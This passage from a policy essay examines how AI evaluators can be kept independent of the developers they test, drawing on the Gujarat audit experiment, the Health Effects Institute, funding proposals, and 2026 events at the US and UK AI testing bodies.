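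Evidence on changing the whole audit firm is mixed too. In Italy, where a firm could serve a client for up to three terms of three years, Cameran and colleagues found signs of better audits in the last term, when the firm could not be reappointed. In separate work, Cameran and others found that the quality of audited earnings was lower in the first three years after a change. New auditors may need time to learn the client's business, which could explain both results. In Spain, Ruiz-Barbadillo and colleagues found no sign that compulsory rotation made auditors more willing to warn that a struggling company might fail.

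Gujarat's old system suggests why rotating auditors often works poorly. Audit firms had to leave a factory after three years, yet false passes were common. A factory that chooses its next auditor can still pick a lenient one, and audit firms know this. Rotation doesn't change that unless someone else chooses the auditor.

Frequent rotation could also be a problem in AI, because an evaluator may need months to understand a developer's models and internal systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year in fields where getting to know a client takes time. That seems sensible for AI, as long as the developer has no say in the next assignment.

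### A research institute that car makers help fund

The Health Effects Institute (HEI), an American organisation that has studied the health effects of air pollution since 1980, shows another way to keep funders from influencing results. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has traditionally provided about half of its core budget. Vehicle makers provide the other half, and each company's contribution depends on its share of US sales. A company therefore can't pay more to gain influence over a particular study.

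The sponsors don't choose the studies either. One committee of independent scientists selects and oversees the research, and a second committee, which had no part in choosing it, reviews the results. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* cites HEI as a model for AI and concludes from it that funders and reviewers should be separate.

HEI's best-known test came from a dispute over the Harvard Six Cities study. In 1993, Harvard researchers who had followed about 8,000 adults for 14 to 16 years reported that, after adjusting for smoking and other risks, death rates were 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. The EPA used the study to support strict new limits on fine particles in 1997. Industry groups and some members of Congress demanded the raw data, which Harvard was reluctant to release because it had promised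 participants confidentiality.

Harvard instead asked HEI to arrange an independent reanalysis. HEI chose a team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa, which checked the original records, repeated the calculations and tried other statistical methods. Its 2000 report identified some errors, but correcting them changed the difference in death rates only from 26% to 28%. The team also found that the link between pollution and death was stronger among people with less education, which the original study had not examined in the same way.

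Most car makers would not have chosen this result, since it supported tighter limits on pollution. But it is only one case, and nobody can compare it with what HEI would have published if only the government, or only industry, had funded it. HEI's procedures are therefore less well tested than Gujarat's, though the institute has used them for much longer.

HEI's job is also easier than an AI evaluator's in one respect, because it mostly studies pollution in general and its findings rarely help one car maker at the expense of another. A test of a single AI model can help or hurt one developer relative to its competitors. HEI's work is therefore closer to AISI's Alignment Project, or to research into better testing methods, than to deciding whether OpenAI's next model is safe. But its reanalysis could be a good template for handling disputes about AI tests, because an independent team could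 check confidential data without making it public.

### Three proposals for AI

Several recent proposals would stop AI companies from choosing and paying their own evaluators. In September 2026, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* called for a federal clearinghouse that would accredit private auditors and assign them to audits. It argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies, so the government should oversee private auditors instead of relying only on its own experts.

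An earlier plan, from Tech Policy Press, would create a common fund run by an independent non-profit. *Key Institutional Considerations*, published in November 2026, goes further and proposes a law requiring companies to pay. The table compares the three on the points that mattered most in Gujarat.

| | Federation of American Scientists | Tech Policy Press | *Key Institutional Considerations* |
|---|---|---|---|
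| Who sets the fee? | A federal scheme that companies opt into | A formula, such as 0.05% of a company's spending on AI infrastructure and equipment | A fund administrator, with approval from a public body |
| Who can stop paying? | Any company that opts out | Any company, because the fund is voluntary | No covered company can do so legally |
| Who assigns the evaluator? | The clearinghouse | The fund | A committee appointed through the fund |
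| How would it find enough evaluators? | Accreditation and funding for new auditing firms | Steadier funding for qualified assessors | Training and grants for new evaluators |

#### Who sets the fee, and who can stop paying?

Tech Policy Press calculated that a 0.05% fee would raise roughly $10 million to $50 million from each top company. Two contributions at the upper end would exceed AISI's annual budget. A formula like this also leaves companies less room to bargain than a donation does. HEI's sales-based contributions work similarly.

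The fee also has to cover the cost of honest work. In Gujarat, price competition pushed the price of an audit below the cost of taking the measurements, and the experiment replaced it with a flat rate. *Key Institutional Considerations* proposes that evaluators submit bids and that the administrator compare prices only among those good enough to do the job. That should prevent the worst corner-cutting, but a team that plans to spend longer trying to break a model's safeguards will cost more, so it could still lose to a team that plans to stop sooner.

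A voluntary scheme has a more basic weakness, because the companies with the most to hide have the best reason to stay out. Even in Gujarat, where the law required audits, about 30% of the factories in the study submitted no report in a typical year. Some had closed or argued that the rule did not cover them, but Duflo and colleagues also found signs that especially dirty factories had avoided reporting. AI companies may likewise leave a clearinghouse after a bad report if they are free to do so.

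A company could instead put money it cannot take back into a trust. Meta did this with an initial $130 million over six years for its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts. The board needs the trustees' agreement to end a member's contract early. But as *Key Institutional Considerations* points out, the board still needs Meta to top up the trust. Guaranteeing several years of funding therefore delays the pressure on an evaluator but does not remove it.

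Compulsory fees solve this problem but can create others. *Key Institutional Considerations* cites the fees that drug companies pay the FDA as a precedent, but those fees came with review deadlines that may have affected drug safety. Companies should therefore not be able to trade their payments for faster or narrower tests. The paper also cites the US audit regulator, which companies must fund by law. This precedent is only partial, because the fee pays for oversight of auditors and companies still choose their own auditors.

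#### Who assigns, and are there enough evaluators?

None of the three proposals would let a company pick its own evaluator. In *Key Institutional Considerations*, a company could object to an assignment only by documenting a conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications. This resembles the Gujarat system, except that a committee would choose or rotate evaluators instead of drawing them at random.

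A committee can match a biology expert with a biology test, which a pure lottery can't, but companies can lobby the committee. As a compromise, the committee could decide who is qualified and then draw from that list at random.

Assigning auditors at random requires several to choose from, and this may be the hardest part of the Gujarat system to copy. The state had 42 audit firms working in the first year of the experiment, and more auditors volunteered than the new system could use. Only a few organisations can assess a leading AI developer. By early 2024, the US government had heard complaints about a shortage of people, computing and data, according to *Fund and facilitate growth of the accountability ecosystem* (2024) by NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that advises on technology policy.

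The number of staff may be less of an obstacle than the number of organisations. METR's assessment of Anthropic took the equivalent of 27.5 weeks of one person's work. Assessing five developers this way twice a year would take 275 such weeks, or about six full-time people. Assessing other dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, would take more people with different skills. But even with plenty of staff, if only three organisations are qualified and one has ties to the developer, only two are left to draw from.

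Demand for auditors is likely to grow soon because Illinois will require large developers to have annual independent audits from 2028, with auditors who are "financially independent" of them. If there are too few auditors by then, the state may have to choose between weak independence rules and late audits. Funding auditor training now would be better than facing that choice.

#### Re-checks and bonuses

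The AI proposals pay less attention to the other half of the Gujarat package, which included going back to factories to repeat measurements. *Key Institutional Considerations* comes closest. It proposes reviewing the quality of randomly chosen evaluations and reserving money to repeat disputed tests. Evaluators who do poor work could lose future assignments. But most of the reviews would examine the evaluator's records rather than repeat the test.

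Accuracy bonuses would be hard to copy in AI evaluation. A chimney's emissions have a true value that a second team can measure, but two good teams might get different results when they try to break an AI model's safeguards, because one of them had a better idea. If pay depended on two teams agreeing, evaluators might stick to obvious tests that another team would be sure to repeat. Paying evaluators more for every fault they find would encourage exaggeration, and *Key Institutional Considerations* rules out such payments. For now, using re-checks to spot careless work would be safer than using them to set pay.

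### Credits and access outside the fund

A rule that covers only payments can miss what an AI evaluator most needs from a company. If a pooled fund had paid for METR's work at Anthropic, Anthropic could still have given METR free tokens, as it did in 2026, and could have given more to evaluators it liked. The fund would have worked as planned, by preventing a direct fee, but METR would still have depended on Anthropic.

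Neither Tech Policy Press nor *Key Institutional Considerations* sets a rule for computing credits, although the latter would stop suppliers of computing from voting on who gets the work. The simplest solution would be for the fund to buy tokens and computing at normal prices. Alternatively, every developer could owe the fund a fixed amount of computing, which the fund would share out. Either way, evaluators would have no reason to be grateful to a particular company.

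Model access is harder to secure, because a fund can't buy it from a company that refuses to provide it. India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change dealt with the equivalent problem by giving government-assigned auditors the right to enter a site, take samples and see relevant documents. *Key Institutional Considerations* proposes a similar approach for AI. Before testing begins, evaluators would list the evidence they need, and an arbitrator could order a company to provide it. If evidence was still missing, the evaluator could report that the evidence was insufficient, so a company couldn't pass by withholding information.

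Even if evaluators had a legal right to see a model, the company could send a slightly different version from the one it plans to release, answer questions slowly, or help some evaluators more than others. Factories in Gujarat had a similar advantage because they knew their audit dates and could turn on their pollution controls for the day. The surprise re-checks made this advance notice less useful.

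An AI evaluator could do something similar after a model's release. A second team, using ordinary paid accounts that the company does not know about, could repeat some of the safeguard tests and compare the results with the pre-release report. This would not require the developer's cooperation or a new law. Evaluators would still need a right of access to test models that a company keeps for internal use, or to run tests that require the safeguards to be off.

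## Does public funding alone make an evaluator independent?

A government could avoid most of the problems with company money by refusing all of it and paying its evaluators from taxes. The evaluators would still need access to companies' models, but they would not owe anyone for a grant or free tokens. However, they would depend more on the politicians who set their budget, choose their director and decide what they may publish.

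The US centre, CAISSI, gets nearly all its known funding from the government, which makes it a useful but imperfect test of public funding. Scale helps with its research, and developers choose whether to give it access. But its main troubles in 2026 came from the US government.

### A director who lasted four days

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead the centre. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the White House removed him after four days, and that observers partly blamed the administration's hostility to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models.

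The department described it differently. An official thanked Burns for being willing to serve but said the department had "decided to move in a different direction", according to *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026). On this account, Burns was still in the hiring process when the department picked Chris Fall, an official from President Trump's first term.

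Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, said Burns had given up shares to take the job. Ball joined OpenAI in June, according to Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026). If his claim about Burns is true, Burns had already dealt with the financial conflict, much as Ian Hogarth did at AISI.

A government can reasonably worry about a former Anthropic employee overseeing tests of Anthropic's models, because selling shares does not end friendships or change someone's outlook. But the usual remedy is recusal from those tests, and the department did not mention a conflict of interest in its public explanation. The centre also kept Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI, as its head of AI safety, so experience at an AI company evidently did not in itself disqualify someone.

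The episode could also make it harder to hire people without ties to companies. A researcher who has to give up valuable shares for a government job will be less willing to do so if the job might disappear within a week.

### The halt in published reports

In May the Commerce Department deleted a section of its website about the centre's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI without explaining why. On 2 June President Trump ordered the Treasury and two security agencies to develop classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities. The head of the National Security Agency, one of the two, would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers.

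A week later, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, had told the centre to pause its public reports while the government carried out the order. The Journal relied on unnamed sources, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The reported instruction came as concern grew that criminals could use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

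Some secrecy about working attacks is sensible, but an overall score usually wouldn't help criminals. AISI handles similar risks by omitting details, and UK AISI published results on the hacking abilities of two open-weight models that July. A general pause therefore seems broader than security required.

The pause was also only partial. CAISI published its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) on 8 July, and two weeks later it published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) jointly with UK AISI. Both reports were about Chinese models. In the second, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models averaged 28.5.

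If the pause applied mainly to American models, customers could still read about weaknesses in Chinese models but not in American ones. That would benefit American developers even if the White House acted only for security reasons.

Members of both parties objected. On 26 June Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to the White House asking it to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). On 13 August Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, wrote to the commerce secretary asking him to justify the blocked reports, the deleted agreements and the changes of director (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). Khanna also cited reports that the centre had stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. Under the administration's own AI plan, the centre was supposed to study both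 and publish "as appropriate".

### A second departure and a new reporting line

Fall resigned in July after three months. Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns* quotes no reason from him, but a Commerce Department official said his appointment was always meant to be temporary. The department's April statement had simply called him the next director. Khanna's letter describes him as "ousted", which the department's account contradicts. Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, took over as acting director, and the centre still had no permanent director by November.

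In October the news site The Information reported, citing an unnamed White House official, that three of the centre's senior staff would move to the White House. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November two unnamed former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its offices.

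According to ABC News, critics fear that the White House could soften or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money.

Events earlier in the year give the second view some support. The centre seems to have tested one of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models only days before the government restricted them both. Yet Transformer found that the centre's work had little influence on the decision, which came out of a struggle among the president's advisers and several business leaders. Even an independent evaluator can achieve very little if no one listens to it.

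That struggle also shows how companies could influence a tax-funded evaluator without giving it anything. They can lobby the officials who supervise it, and those officials can delay a report or replace a director. There is no public evidence that anyone has changed one of the centre's findings, but supervisors who can keep a whole report private can withhold its findings without changing them.

An informal reporting line makes this harder to check. Congress could ask to see a formal order that delayed a report, but a suggestion made in a meeting may leave no record. Staff who have seen two directors leave in three months may follow such a suggestion without much persuasion.

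### How a small budget creates dependence

A government can also weaken an evaluator by giving it too little money. CAISI's $10 million a year has to cover staff, computing and everything else. Transformer reports that the centre has a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, which brings its resources to about $15 million for 2026.

Salaries are the first problem, because a publicly funded evaluator that cannot match company pay may have to turn to people on leave from a company. New PhDs at AI companies often earn twice the pay cap for most federal workers, and senior researchers earn at least five times the cap, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*.

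The Federation estimates that serious evaluation work also needs millions of dollars' worth of computing a year, which could easily use up a third of the centre's regular budget. The centre would then find it very hard to refuse free computing credits from a developer.

A small budget also reduces an evaluator's bargaining power over access. A small team finds fewer faults for developers to fix, so developers would lose less by turning it away. Transformer notes that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that AISI found and none that the US centre found.

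OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. It may want a more capable tester, or government tests to reassure its customers. It might also prefer voluntary federal testing to a regulator with powers over it. OpenAI could not take back money that Congress had approved, so this support creates a much weaker tie than a donation would. But an evaluator that needs companies to argue for its budget every year still has a reason to stay popular with them.

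The House bill to establish the centre in law would raise its funding to $20 million a year and calls for a study of whether to move it out of NIST. Some lawmakers have considered moving it out of the Commerce Department altogether, because the department's main job is to promote economic growth.

### Britain's two roles

AISI has far more money and over three times as many staff, but the British government also wants AI companies to invest in the country and supply its public services. In February 2025, ministers renamed the institute and, on the same day, announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services. In July 2025, the government signed an agreement with OpenAI that covered possible investment in British data centres and closer technical cooperation with AISI. The Treasury's October 2026 announcement of extra money for AISI also included credits from OpenAI and Anthropic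 for the new biosecurity laboratory.

A minister who hopes that OpenAI will build a data centre has a reason to dislike a damaging report on its models, even if OpenAI has never given AISI any money. This is a conflict between two public goals, like the US centre's double role, and a ban on donations would not remove it.

Nothing in AISI's record suggests that ministers have suppressed its findings. It also has close ties to the centre of government. Jade Leung advises the prime minister, and a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency, became AISI's interim director. Transformer argues that these ties help explain why AISI has more influence in government than its American counterpart. An evaluator can therefore be close to political leaders and still publish its findings.

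But AISI's freedom may depend on ministers' continued goodwill. It is part of the government, and a future prime minister could probably order a halt like the one in Washington.

### Legal protection for unwelcome findings

Other tax-funded bodies don't depend on goodwill alone. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) forecasts Britain's economy and public finances, and its forecasts often embarrass the government that pays for it. A 2011 law requires at least two forecasts a year and gives the OBR full discretion over how it makes them. Its senior members serve terms of up to five years, and the chancellor needs the consent of a parliamentary committee to appoint or dismiss them. The Treasury also plans the OBR's budget several years ahead, which makes it harder to punish an unwelcome forecast with a sudden cut.

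These rules did not stop the chancellor, Kwasi Kwarteng, from announcing large tax cuts in September 2022 without asking the OBR for a forecast. Financial markets reacted badly, and in 2024 Parliament passed a law to ensure that the OBR assesses any major tax or spending plan. A duty to publish is much less useful if a minister can choose when it applies. The law could require an AI evaluator to publish a report whenever a developer releases a model above a certain level of ability, whether or not ministers want one.

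The US Federal Reserve has stronger protection for its leaders. Its governors serve staggered 14-year terms, and the president may remove them only "for cause", according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Supreme Court Rules Trump May Fire Heads of Independent Agencies*. The Fed also funds itself from its own income, so it does not need Congress to approve an annual budget.

There is some evidence that this kind of independence matters. From the 1950s to the 1980s, rich countries with more independent central banks tended to have lower inflation. But voters who dislike inflation may be more likely to want an independent central bank, so legal independence may not explain all of the difference.

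President Trump tested the Federal Reserve's protection by trying to fire Lisa Cook, one of its governors. In June 2026 the Supreme Court refused, by five votes to four, to let the removal go ahead. On the same day, it took similar protection away from another agency.

### What the *Slaughter* decision changed

The other case concerned Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. By law, FTC commissioners served seven-year terms, and the president could remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". President Trump fired Slaughter because keeping her was "inconsistent with" his administration's priorities.

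In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court voted six to three to strike down the FTC's protection against removal and overrule a 1935 precedent. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, so the president must be able to remove anyone who uses that power on the president's behalf. The FTC makes binding rules, judges cases and sues companies, all of which the Court counted as executive. The Federal Reserve kept its protection because the majority in Cook's case found that it does not exercise executive power (DLA Piper, 2026).

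The ruling makes it hard to design an American AI evaluator that is independent of both developers and the president. An evaluator that could force developers to hand over models would not depend on their cooperation, but it would probably be using executive power, so the president could fire its leaders at will. One that only tested models and published the results would have a better claim to protection from removal, but developers could refuse to work with it. Even that claim would be uncertain, because the Court did not define the limits of executive power and CAISI is currently part of an ordinary government department.

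Congress still has other options. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) points out that the Court has never questioned general rules on the procedures agencies must follow. Congress can also require the Senate to confirm an official, or require a minimum number of members to be present before a commission acts. The table applies these points to CAISSI.

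| Protection | Pressure it limits | Could Congress give it to CAISSI? |
|---|---|---|
| Removal only for cause | Firing a director over a finding | Doubtful, especially if CAISSI gains powers over companies |
| Fixed term | Replacing directors after a few months | Yes, but the president could probably still end it early |
| Senate confirmation | Choosing a permanent director without public scrutiny | Yes, though the post could stay empty for longer |
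| Multi-year budget | Cutting funds after a critical report | Probably, since the ruling is about removal, not money |
| Legal duty to publish | Keeping results private | Probably, with exceptions for dangerous details |

A duty to publish would have helped most in 2026, because officials would have needed a legal reason to withhold each report. Congress would have to write the security exception carefully, since officials could otherwise use it to withhold any report. Congress could let the centre hold back attack methods but require it to publish the overall result, the test date and the number of passages it removed. The president could still fire a director who insisted on publishing, but the next director would have the same duty.

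The Federation of American Scientists proposes moving much of the work to a federally funded research centre that an outside organisation would run, as Caltech runs NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Such a centre could pay higher salaries, and the White House could not dismiss its staff directly. But the government would still set its goals and pay for it. The Federation itself mentions complaints that the Department of Energy had micromanaged such centres.
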